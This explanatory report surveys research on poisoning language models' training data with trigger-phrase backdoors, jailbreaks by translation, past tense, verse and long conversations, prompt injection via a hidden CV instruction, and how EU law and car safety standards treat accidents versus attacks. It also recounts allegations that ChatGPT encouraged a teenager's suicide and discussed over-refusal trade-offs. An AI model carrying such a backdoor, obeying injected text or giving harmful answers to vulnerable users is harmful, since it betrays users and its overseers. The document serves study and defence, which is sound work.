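In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of a language model's training data. If so, poisoning larger models would require more documents, because they learn from more text. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish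 after a trigger phrase.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model but only 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. When the team fine-tuned an existing model (trained it further on a smaller dataset), the number of poisoned examples again mattered most, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

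The mixture equation helps to explain why clean text dilutes a backdoor so little. If the trigger occurs in a share p of clean documents and a share q of poisoned ones, the proportion of documents with the trigger that are poisoned is

εq / (εq + (1 − ε)p)

If the trigger never occurs in clean text, p is zero and this proportion is 100%, however small ε is, so everything the model learns about the trigger comes from the attacker. If the trigger occurs in 1% of clean documents and in all the poisoned ones, and ε is 0.1%, the proportion is 9%. The proportion does not explain why roughly 250 documents are enough. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned text to learn the behaviour.

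Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to simple, low-stakes backdoors, such as one that makes a model produce gibberish. In a related experiment, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The study did not test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

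Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with models that operate a computer by issuing commands. They poisoned 0.1% of the text in the first stage of training and used only clean data afterwards. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary text as trigger | Unusual string as trigger |
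|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The ordinary text could appear in a user's own request, so the attacker would not have to do anything once the model was in use. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests, so those tests did not reveal the poisoning.

These results do not show that 250 documents are enough to make a model produce harmful commands, because a poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the unusual string, the largest model produced the command for 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. Later training can also disable a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted one during fine-tuning, then disabled it by training the model on clean examples of preferred answers.

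### Contamination without a clear attacker

Unusual data can enter a training set without anyone trying to change the model, or because someone is trying to change it for a legitimate reason.

| Source of the data | Does anyone want to change the model? | Likely effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Output of earlier models | Usually not | Rare cases disappear |
| The model's own past decisions | Usually not | Old mistakes return as training data |
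| Pictures that artists have altered | Yes, if a developer takes them without permission | Wrong links between words and pictures |
| Propaganda for human readers | No | A bias towards one side |
| Propaganda for crawlers | Yes | A bias towards one side |

As text and pictures from AI models spread online, later models learn from them. If Q_t is the output of one generation of models, the next generation learns from

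(1 − ε)P + εQ_t

and its own output becomes part of the data for the generation after that. Suppose 1% of real road signs are of a rare type, and a model reproduces this share perfectly. If it generates 100 pictures, the chance that none shows the rare sign is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. A new model that learns only from those 100 pictures may then never have seen the sign, and neither will any model that learns only from its output. Fresh real data could bring the sign back.

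Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that indiscriminate training on generated content made rare events vanish and narrowed the models' behaviour, according to a summary in *Context Collapse* (2026). *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says collapse is inevitable if models learn from generated data alone. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) explains that adding generated data to real data can have a very different effect from replacing the real data, but avoiding collapse still depends on certain conditions. *Context Collapse* also reports a theoretical result that as little as 0.1% generated data in the training set can stop a model from improving further.

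Such claims depend partly on the definition of collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. Under that definition, a model could count as collapsed even if each generation improved on the last.

A model's outputs can also be used as labels to train later models, which creates a feedback loop. Suppose a carmaker uses its current sign-recognition model to label new photographs, and the model mistakes stop signs with a certain sticker for speed limit signs. The next model trained on those labels will learn the same mistake, just as if an attacker had planted a backdoor. If someone put the stickers on signs to exploit the loop, the wrong labels could count as data poisoning under Article 15(5) of the AI Act.

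Some artists alter their own pictures to affect models trained on them. Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, makes changes that are hard to see but teach an image generator wrong associations if its developer trains it on the pictures. Artists use it to discourage developers from using their work without permission. It is unclear whether these artists are "unauthorised third parties" under Article 15(5). They need nobody's permission to alter their own pictures, but the developer has not authorised them to alter the model. Jagielski and colleagues mention a related case, in which users craft data to make a model work better for certain groups. A filter that removed every deliberate change would also remove these users' contributions.

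Propaganda can reach a model with or without its author's intent. A campaign may post favourable claims online to persuade readers, and a crawler, a program that collects web pages, may pick them up by accident. Another campaign may post the same words for the crawler to find. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text in public comments would end up in training data. They found comments on 3.4% of web pages, and 71.9% of the comments they inserted into saved copies of such pages survived the conversion to plain text. Of these, 5.5% passed the filters for quality and language, so the overall chance was

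0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try to poison roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data. The estimate relies on one public set of filters, and AI companies may use others.

To measure the effect on a model, the researchers added comments that favoured one company over a competitor. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, their largest model preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced the difference to 2.6 points, and larger models generally retained less of the bias than smaller ones. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, however, backdoors persisted more in larger models. The two studies planted different behaviours and used different training methods, so neither trend necessarily holds for poisoning in general.

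Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could remove comments or filter them separately from a page's main text. This would reduce the effect of both campaigns without developers having to find out which one was meant for the crawler.

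## Jailbreaks and ordinary requests that language models mishandle

People can change a model's behaviour through the words they type, even without access to its training data. Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime, and a jailbreak is a request phrased to make the model answer anyway. Other people get an unsafe answer without trying to get round the refusal, perhaps because they asked in Bengali or because the conversation had gone on for months.

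### Why text has no equivalent of a small pixel change

Researchers first tried to test language models as they test image classifiers. A model turns each word into a list of numbers, so a tester can treat a sentence as a point x, draw a ball of radius ε around it, and require the same output everywhere inside:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

*The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) explains why this definition suits language badly. Almost no point in the ball corresponds to a word, so a model can fail the test on an input that nobody could type. The ball also leaves out most paraphrases. Swapping single words can turn "the movie was good" into "the film was nice", but not into "an enjoyable thriller". Models also give similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts, so "bad" can lie close to "good" and a small step may reverse the meaning.

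They suggest testing against a linguistic rule instead, such as negating the sentence. If p is the model's performance on the original text and p′ its performance on a text that the rule produces, the model passes when

E[p′] ≥ p − τ

where τ is the loss that the tester will tolerate. The rule can change many words, and the correct answer can change with them. But E is an average, so a model can pass while failing badly on a few phrasings. That makes the test more useful for ordinary users than for attacks. Attack studies usually allow visible changes as long as the meaning stays the same, according to *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), a survey.

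Jailbreaks remove even that limit, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out. Image tests limit the change because the right answer depends on the picture. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog and the classifier answers "dog", nothing has gone wrong. A harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the user typed, so an attacker may type anything. The worst case is then

max over all texts x of h(f(x))

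where h is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. A model that fails on one text in a trillion scores 1, and so does a model that fails every day. Researchers therefore report how often a particular method succeeds within a set number of tries, and such a figure says little about other methods.

Nobody has a formal definition of h either. Researchers usually use another language model to judge the answers, and Rando and colleagues note that many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless.

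### Two ways that safety training fails

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes, which they call competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Developers train a language model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak can exploit these competing objectives by adding a harmless-looking instruction that the model cannot easily follow while refusing. When researchers reversed one set of such instructions so that they no longer discouraged refusal, GPT-4 gave no forbidden answers in the test.

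Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may understand a request in a rare language or an unusual encoding without having learned to refuse it in that form.

This is a distribution shift only relative to the safety training data. Let P_pre be the distribution of text in pretraining and P_safe the distribution of requests in safety training. The model can handle text that is common under P_pre, but it refuses dependably only when a request resembles those drawn from P_safe. The risky requests are common enough under P_pre for the model to understand them but rare under P_safe.

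Fog usually makes a classifier less able to do its job. Here the model keeps its abilities after the shift but no longer refuses, which is why Wei and colleagues describe jailbreaks as drawing out unsafe abilities rather than causing errors. An ordinary accuracy test could therefore miss the problem. If a developer improves a model's Bengali without adding Bengali to the safety training, the model's accuracy will rise and its unsafe answers may become more useful to an attacker. Wei and colleagues also argue that making models larger may worsen this mismatch between abilities and safety training.

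Attacks designed around the two causes succeeded on more than 96% of the requests tested on leading models of 2023, including all 32 taken from the developers' own safety tests. This supports the explanation but does not show how much each cause contributes, because one attack can exploit both. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the account a prominent hypothesis and says researchers still do not understand well enough why safeguards fail. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support for mismatched generalisation.

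Competing objectives are easiest to exploit on purpose, but mismatched generalisation can, without any attacker, affect anyone whose normal way of writing differs from the examples used in safety training. In a related case, Shaib and colleagues found that links between sentence structure and topic can weaken safety training.

### The same request in ten languages

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured unsafe answers separately for innocent and malicious users. Native speakers translated 315 harmful English requests into nine other languages. The researchers sent the translations unchanged to represent innocent users, who are not trying to get round a safeguard, and added a well-known jailbreak instruction in English to represent malicious ones. They also simulated an attacker who tries one language after another until one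 works.

| Test | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Average of nine other languages | 10.2% | 6.0% |
| Any language that works | 44.8% | 27.3% |
| Average of nine languages, with jailbreak instruction | 80.9% | 40.7% |

Unsafe answers were most common in languages with little text on the web. In Bengali, which has about 285 million native speakers, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 28.3% of the requests and GPT-4 to 12.7%. Both models date from June 2023, so the figures do not describe current systems.

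The gap between 10.2% and 80.9% doesn't isolate the effect of intent, because the jailbreak instruction alone raised ChatGPT's rate of unsafe responses in English from 0.6% to 72.1%. The rise from 10.2% to 44.8% is a cleaner comparison because it uses the same translations with no added instruction. An innocent user gets the result for the language they speak, while an attacker can keep whichever result is unsafe. This is the same difference between average and worst-case selection that applies to camera angles.

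Some requests must also be risky in several languages at once, because if each language failed independently, at least 62% of requests would have produced an unsafe answer in one or more of the nine.

A Bengali speaker and an English speaker with a translation program can send the same message. The provider may be able to use account history to tell the two users apart, but it can't do so from the words. Deng and colleagues had a model write safety examples in many languages and trained ChatGPT on them. Unsafe answers fell by 6.24 percentage points for the plain translations and by 20.92 points for those with the jailbreak instruction, but the training also made the model somewhat less useful.

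### Past tense and wrong refusals

Putting a harmful request in the past tense can be enough to get round a refusal. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had a model reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. GPT-4o answered 1% of the requests when asked directly, 57% after one rewording, and 88% when the researchers tried up to 20 rewordings of each and counted any success. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate rose from 0% to 53% over 20 tries. The future tense worked less well on every model they compared.

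These figures depend on the judge as well as the model. For the same attack, GPT-4o's rate was 88% with GPT-4 as the judge and 65% with a Llama model as the judge. Changing the tense can also change what a reader would reasonably infer from a request. Historians ask how people did dangerous things, and a general answer may be appropriate for them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that many of the answers from OpenAI's o1 models were too general to help an attacker much.

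The gap was easy to close for this one style by training GPT-3.5 Turbo further on a mixture of ordinary conversations and refusals of past-tense requests. The retrained model was then tested on 100 borderline but harmless requests to measure how often it refused them.

| Share of refusals in the extra training | Past-tense attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
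| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A provider that looked only at attacks would prefer the 5% mixture to the 2% one, but the model would then refuse ordinary users' borderline questions more than a fifth of the time when it should answer them. These wrong refusals are also robustness failures, even though they happen without an attack. The researchers think more data would improve the trade-off.

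### Verse and other styles

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, tested 25 models with harmful requests written in verse. Twenty hand-written poems drew unsafe answers 62% of the time. These poems might have been unusually effective, so the researchers also had a model turn 1,200 requests from a standard safety benchmark into verse. With one attempt per prompt, unsafe answers rose from 8% for the prose originals to 43% for the poems.

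The word "universal" in the paper's title is too strong. DeepSeek's models gave unsafe answers to 72% of the converted poems, OpenAI's to 9% and Anthropic's to 5%. One small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was slightly safer on verse than on prose. Smaller models in the same family tended to refuse more often, possibly because they could not work out what the poem was asking. If so, more capable successors may lose this protection. The study also does not isolate which part of verse matters, such as metaphor, rhythm or storytelling.

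In April 2026, the same research group extended the work in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), which disguised harmful requests as exercises in literary, bureaucratic or theological interpretation. Across 31 models, direct requests produced unsafe answers 3.8% of the time, while the rates for the five disguises ranged from 36.8% to 64.7%. Anthropic's models had the lowest rate for disguised requests, at 16.7%. The disguises change the style of a request and also give the model a legitimate-looking task that competes with refusing, so the results cannot show how much of the effect comes from unfamiliar wording.

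Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) obtained a very different result with plainer changes. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, they wrote 370 harmful requests in five forms (the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages, and an indirect question) and tested them on five models from 2024 and 2025. No form was consistently the most dangerous. Of 20 comparisons with the original wording, six showed a statistically significant difference, and in most of those six the changed form produced fewer unsafe answers.

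The average hid changes in the answers to individual requests. Depending on the model, 5–13% of requests answered safely in the original wording got an unsafe answer in at least one other form. To rule out chance, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording to two of the models five times, and no safe answer became unsafe. Rewording also made the models refuse 6–18% of a set of harmless requests that they had previously answered. Errors in both directions suggest that the boundary between answering and refusing is unstable in general, although the harmless and harmful requests were not closely matched.

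Turning requests into verse raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsafe rate from 10% to 67% in the verse study, while turning them into indirect questions lowered it from 15% to 7% in this one. The studies used different requests and judges, and Zhou's team cut answers short, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. The opposite effects still show that "rewording" is too broad a perturbation set for a robustness claim, much as "corruption" was for images. A provider needs to name the languages, tenses and styles it tested, and say whether it reports the average result across them or the worst.

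### Long conversations

Some failures involve no unusual wording. In an August 2025 blog post, "Helping people when they need it most", OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the post also set out plans to improve how the company blocks content and to make emergency services easier to reach.

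Mismatched generalisation may explain the problem. If most safety examples are short, a conversation of several hundred messages is very unlike any in which the model learned to refuse. Attackers can use length deliberately, and Rando and colleagues list very long inputs among the known ways to dilute safeguards. A lonely user who writes every evening can produce an equally long input without intending to dilute them.

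Long use raises the risk even if the safeguards never weaken. If one reply in 1,000 to a vulnerable person is unsafe, and replies are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in 3,000 is about 95%. A test that scores single replies would show an error rate of 0.1%. If safeguards also weaken as conversations get longer, the risk is higher, and only a test with long conversations can measure by how much.

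### The dispute over misuse in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and dissuaded him from telling his parents, according to *Raine v. OpenAI*, an encyclopedia article on the case. The complaint says he began using the chatbot as a study aid in September 2024, according to a summary by the law firm Tyson & Mendes. The parents are suing for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They also say OpenAI had technology to block users who sought copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm.

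OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a November 2025 court filing, the company said the chatbot had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot that he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. The company's defence includes misuse of ChatGPT and limits on OpenAI's liability, according to Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.

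"Misuse" can mean breaking a provider's rules or deliberately getting round a safeguard. Someone in distress may break a rule about self-harm by asking for what it forbids, without trying to get round a safeguard. The failure would look more like a jailbreak if a court accepted that the user had deliberately got round a safeguard, and more like a lack of robustness if it found that a vulnerable user had talked to the chatbot in a foreseeable way.

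The number of times ChatGPT recommended help cannot settle the question alone, because other replies in the same conversations may have been harmful. Even harmful replies would not alone prove that the chatbot caused the death. The full transcripts are better evidence. OpenAI (2025) says in a statement on the litigation that it gave them to the court under seal and that the family then chose to keep only part of them sealed.

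The case was still in progress in March 2026, and there appears to be no ruling yet on the misuse defence. It is now part of a much larger dispute. In July 2026, lawyers told a California judge that about two dozen lawsuits over harm linked to ChatGPT could soon become 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In October 2026, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

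### Instructions that nobody planted

In a jailbreak, the user wants the forbidden answer, whereas in a prompt injection the model treats text from another source as an instruction, often against the user's wishes. The source could be a web page, an email or a document that the user asked the model to summarise.

The draft European cybersecurity standard prEN 18282, by CEN and CENELEC, distinguishes direct prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the system crafted instructions during the interaction, from indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker embeds them in data that the system processes later. Direct prompt injection, as defined here, includes many jailbreaks. Both definitions require an attacker who wants to influence the system contrary to its intended use.

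A language model can mistake text for a command even when nobody is attacking it. Suppose an employer uses a model to rank job applications. One applicant hides an instruction in a CV to rank it first. Another, who has worked as a recruiter, includes a writing sample that says "Invite this candidate to an interview." If the model follows both sentences, only the hidden instruction is an injection under the draft, although in both cases the model made the same mistake of treating part of a document as a command. Keeping instructions separate from data would address both cases, but a filter that looks for signs of hostile intent would probably miss the writing sample.

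The road signs that Chang and colleagues studied raise the same difficulty, but a car has to obey some signs. An assistant that reads documents rarely needs to follow instructions in them, so its developer can apply a stricter rule.

### Users who are allowed to use the system

Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity than to robustness in the AI Act, because jailbreaks exploit a weakness to get past safety limits. But Article 15(5), the cybersecurity rule for high-risk systems, refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties", and the person who jailbreaks a system is often a paying customer or an employee of the organisation that uses it.

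A provider could argue that "unauthorised" describes the act rather than the person, since an employee may have permission to use a recruitment tool but not to defeat its safeguards. Even so, the words "third party" fit an outside applicant with a doctored CV much better than the employee. A court might read the phrase broadly because the rule is meant to keep systems from being used against their intended purpose, but the text doesn't settle whether it should.

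Article 55 avoids this problem. It covers the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", which under recital 115 includes protection against "malicious use" and the "circumvention of safety measures". Neither phrase requires a third party, so a customer's jailbreak is covered. Providers must also carry out and document adversarial testing.

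Article 55 has a different gap. Nolte and colleagues found no explicit robustness duty for general-purpose models equivalent to the one Article 15(4) sets for high-risk systems. The recital clearly covers someone who translates a request into Bengali to avoid a refusal, but it has no comparable wording for someone who writes in Bengali because it is their language. Neither article applies to general-purpose models without systemic risk, though Article 15 applies to any high-risk system they form part of.

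The draft standard prEN 18282 mainly concerns high-risk systems. Clause 10.6 covers threats related to generative models, but the standard's definitions exclude much of what ordinary users encounter. A request in verse is hardly the "small perturbation" of an adversarial example, and an accidental failure is not an attack. The definition of cybersecurity refers to "malicious third parties", so it is unclear whether it covers a customer who jailbreaks a model. The introduction is more helpful because it tells providers to consider "foreseeable misuse" when they decide how much protection is appropriate.

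| Case | Article 15, in a high-risk system | Cybersecurity duty in Article 55 | prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer deliberately gets round a refusal | Article 15(5), if the customer is an unauthorised third party | Covered | Direct prompt injection, if the request contains crafted instructions |
| A Bengali speaker gets an unsafe answer by accident | Article 15(4) | Not clearly covered | Not an attack |
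| An applicant hides an instruction in a CV | Article 15(5) | Covered | Indirect prompt injection |
| The model obeys a harmless quotation in a CV | Article 15(4) | Not clearly covered | Not an attack |

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models also classifies risks by harm. Bisconti and colleagues list its four areas of systemic risk as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. An answer that helped someone make a biological weapon would fall in the same area whether the person had asked in verse to avoid a refusal or had simply asked in a language that the safety training neglected. The Code can therefore apply to some accidental failures that the cybersecurity duty does not clearly cover.

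Galisai and colleagues go further and suggest that probably no provider in their study is robust enough to comply with the EU's requirements. Their success rates are weak evidence for that, because the requests came from a general safety benchmark. The group's earlier study placed defamation, sexual content and self-harm under "harmful manipulation", a category meant for systemic risks. Few defamatory or sexual answers would threaten society as a whole. A chatbot that fails one distressed person in a long conversation may do grave harm, but that case also fits the category poorly, especially if nobody set out to manipulate anyone.

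## How rules for cars, aircraft and medical devices separate accident from attack

The AI Act's separate duties for accidents and attacks do not apply yet, but carmakers have worked with a similar division for years. ISO published a standard on faults in vehicle electronics in 2011 and one on vehicle cybersecurity in 2021, according to a timeline in *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues* (2025). Two newer ISO documents cover hazards that arise without a fault and the use of AI, and a United Nations regulation makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new vehicle models.

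### Five documents for one car

ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018, covers faults such as broken hardware and software bugs. It requires makers to list hazardous events and rate each one for severity (from 1 to 3), exposure, meaning how often the situation arises (1 to 4), and how hard it is for the people involved to avoid harm (1 to 3). The sum of the three ratings gives the safety level:

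10 → D, 9 → C, 8 → B, 7 → A

Suppose a driverless car could fail to brake at a stop sign. If the crash could kill someone (3), the car meets stop signs all the time (4) and nobody on board can intervene (3), the total is 10, which puts the hazard at Level D. That level requires the strictest design and test measures, while a total below 7 requires only ordinary quality management.

ISO 26262 assumes that a car is safe if it works as intended. ISO 21448 covers cars that behave dangerously even when nothing has malfunctioned, for example because they cannot perceive their surroundings correctly. According to ISO (2022), this problem is especially relevant to machine learning. Manufacturers have to identify weaknesses in a car's specification or performance, and the conditions that could trigger them, such as low sun. They then test the hazardous scenarios they know about, estimate the remaining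 risk from unknown ones, and monitor cars on the road. ISO 21448 includes foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention, but excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate "feature abuse".

ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks. Makers list what needs protection, how someone could compromise it and what harm would follow. They rate the impact and feasibility of each attack, combine the ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5, and decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. According to *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), one way to rate feasibility is to add up scores for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attack needs.

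These standards are voluntary, but UN Regulation 155 is binding in the countries that apply it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires a maker to hold a certificate for its cybersecurity management, valid for up to three years, and to carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment for each vehicle type. The maker must test its security measures before approval and report on new attacks at least once a year. The approval authority also has vehicles tested, mainly for risks the assessment rated high. The UK's Vehicle Certification Agency notes in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the regulation's requirements correspond closely to ISO/SAE 21434.

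ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in vehicles, extends the two safety standards with requirements for analysing datasets, testing AI components and deciding when to retrain a model. It leaves hazard analysis to the other standards, and ISO (2024) does not list ISO/SAE 21434 in its table of related publications. A team could therefore follow the AI specification and still need a separate process for attacks on the same model.

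### How often and how easily

Safety and security ratings use different measures of likelihood. Exposure in ISO 26262 depends on how often a situation occurs, while attack feasibility is how easily someone could carry out an attack successfully (ISO/SAE, 2021). If several routes lead to the same harm, the security standard suggests using the feasibility of the easiest one. This resembles the difference between average and worst-case tests of a classifier, so separating cases by intent also changes the rule for choosing which scenarios count toward the rating.

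Evidence from one analysis therefore may not carry over to the other. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe a car that brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In their example, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians. With an allowance for the limited data, the estimated failure rates are

p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002, p₃ = 3/1002

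The car fails to brake if at least two sensors miss the pedestrian. If the sensors fail independently, the probability is

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

or about one in 91,000. An attacker who can reliably blind the best sensor raises the probability to about 0.5%, because both of the others must then work. An attacker who can blind two sensors makes the car fail every time. The same design can be excellent against accidents and poor against an attack, and the first calculation gives no warning of this.

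A road sign is harder to protect this way because radar cannot read its wording. A stored map could provide a second source, and Regulation 155 suggests comparing data from different sources to counter manipulated sensor data.

### A sticker as dirt, vandalism, a prank or an attack

If a car misses a stop sign because of a mark on it, but the camera and software are working as designed, ISO 26262 is unlikely to apply. Werling and colleagues give a similar example about potholes, which the standard addresses only if the specification already requires the car to handle bad road surfaces.

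Dirt on a road sign belongs in the ISO 21448 analysis. ISO's overview of causes includes weather and "passive infrastructure", which would cover a road sign. The safety team should list dirty signs as a triggering condition and test the car with them. A vandal's sticker belongs in the same analysis, because the vandal has changed the car's surroundings without using or attacking the car.

A computed patch belongs in the ISO/SAE 21434 analysis, where the security team could list the camera data or the recognition result as the asset. The team would also have to rate how feasible the attack is. Anyone can put a sticker on a public sign, but designing a patch that works on a commercial car takes more skill, and most attempts in the car-park tests by Wang and colleagues failed.

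Regulation 155 is less specific about such a patch. Its list of threats includes false messages, interference with sensors, and a magnet that tampers with a gearbox sensor, but not altered road signs. The magnet is the closest example, although it acts on a part of the car. Makers must also consider "any other relevant risk", so the patch is not exempt. However, an authority checking an assessment against the list would not notice if it left out altered signs.

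The hardest case is a prank, such as drawing on a sign to see whether cars misread it. A journalist once tried this with marker pens and a Mazda. Such a prank would go untested if the safety team excluded it as a cybersecurity threat while the security team looked only for ways into the car's electronics and treated a drawing on a sign as part of the road environment.

| Mark on the sign | Analysis that should include it | How a maker could miss it |
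|---|---|---|
| Dirt | ISO 21448 | The team tests only clean signs |
| Vandal's sticker | ISO 21448 | The team assumes that anything deliberate is a security matter |
| Prank aimed at cars | Probably ISO/SAE 21434 | Each team leaves it to the other |
| Computed patch | ISO/SAE 21434 and Regulation 155 | The team lists only attacks on the car itself |

Regulation 155 treats some accidents as threats, along with attacks. It defines a threat as a "potential cause of an unwanted incident", and its list includes data lost through accidents at a cloud provider and leaks caused by administrators' mistakes. This gives engineers a precedent for including accidents in a security analysis when the harm and the remedy are similar to those for an attack.

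### What the teams have to share

ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 both require companies to maintain communication between safety and cybersecurity specialists. ISO/SAE 21434 also relies on the concept part of ISO 26262 and takes its ratings for safety damage from there, according to the software company LDRA. If the safety team has already worked out how badly a missed stop sign could injure people, the security team can use the same scale. Regulation 155 requires approval authorities to have staff who understand automotive risk assessment, and gives the two safety standards as examples of what they should know.

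Even if a carmaker's safety and security teams communicate, someone still has to decide which team tests the sticker and how to handle reports from the road. Makers have to monitor both safety problems and attacks, but a misread sign could be either, and the car's logs will rarely show who put a mark on it. A maker could send every such report to both teams until someone finds the cause. This would duplicate some work, but it is safer than asking the first engineer who sees the report to guess whether the mark was deliberate.

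### Evidence of gaps and repeated work

Published safety cases show the split between accident and attack. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents the safety case for a machine-learning system that brakes for pedestrians. It leaves out security entirely because ISO 21448, then still a draft, excluded attacks. This follows the standard correctly, and the omission is disclosed in the paper, but a reader who saw only the title could easily assume that "safe" covered pedestrians wearing adversarial patterns.

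Werling and colleagues describe the framework behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. They report that overlapping standards caused redundant work and, in some cases, could leave gaps in responsibility. Their detailed criticism concerns the two main safety standards, not cybersecurity. One of the two, ISO 21448, has its own terms and procedures, so engineers have to keep two sets of documents consistent, although much of the development work is the same. The team found it simpler to combine the two standards for highly automated cars.

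Werling and colleagues also object that ISO 26262 expects engineers to resolve every error they identify. This is unrealistic for a system that recognises pedestrians or signs, because further tests will find more errors however much engineers improve it. ISO 21448 accepts some remaining risk, but they find it vague about how to turn an acceptable accident rate for the whole car into requirements for each component. In their view, ISO/PAS 8800, the AI specification, does not solve this problem. ISO lists both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision.

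Even without an attacker, engineers can disagree about which standard applies. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts sensor failures by root cause. Broken hardware mostly belongs under ISO 26262 and fog under ISO 21448, but a cracked lens that lets in moisture involves both. A sensor that slowly loses its calibration with age could come under either, depending on the analysis. Removing intent from the classification would therefore still leave some boundaries unclear.

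This evidence comes from engineers' experience and worked examples. It shows that gaps and duplication can occur, but not how many accidents they have caused or how much money they waste.

### Joint analysis

One solution is to apply a safety process to attacks. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) uses the improvement cycle of ISO 21448 to identify which parts of a system would fail if someone compromised some of its sensors. The standard excludes attacks, but both analyses examine whether the car stays safe with bad sensor data.

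Other methods combine the two analyses from the start. SAHARA, which Macher and colleagues proposed in 2015, joins the automotive hazard analysis with STRIDE, a checklist of six types of computer security threat. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies the hazard and threat analyses side by side to a car's perception system. Both analyses start from the same description of the system and then examine five weaknesses of neural networks, including poor generalisation and lack of robustness.

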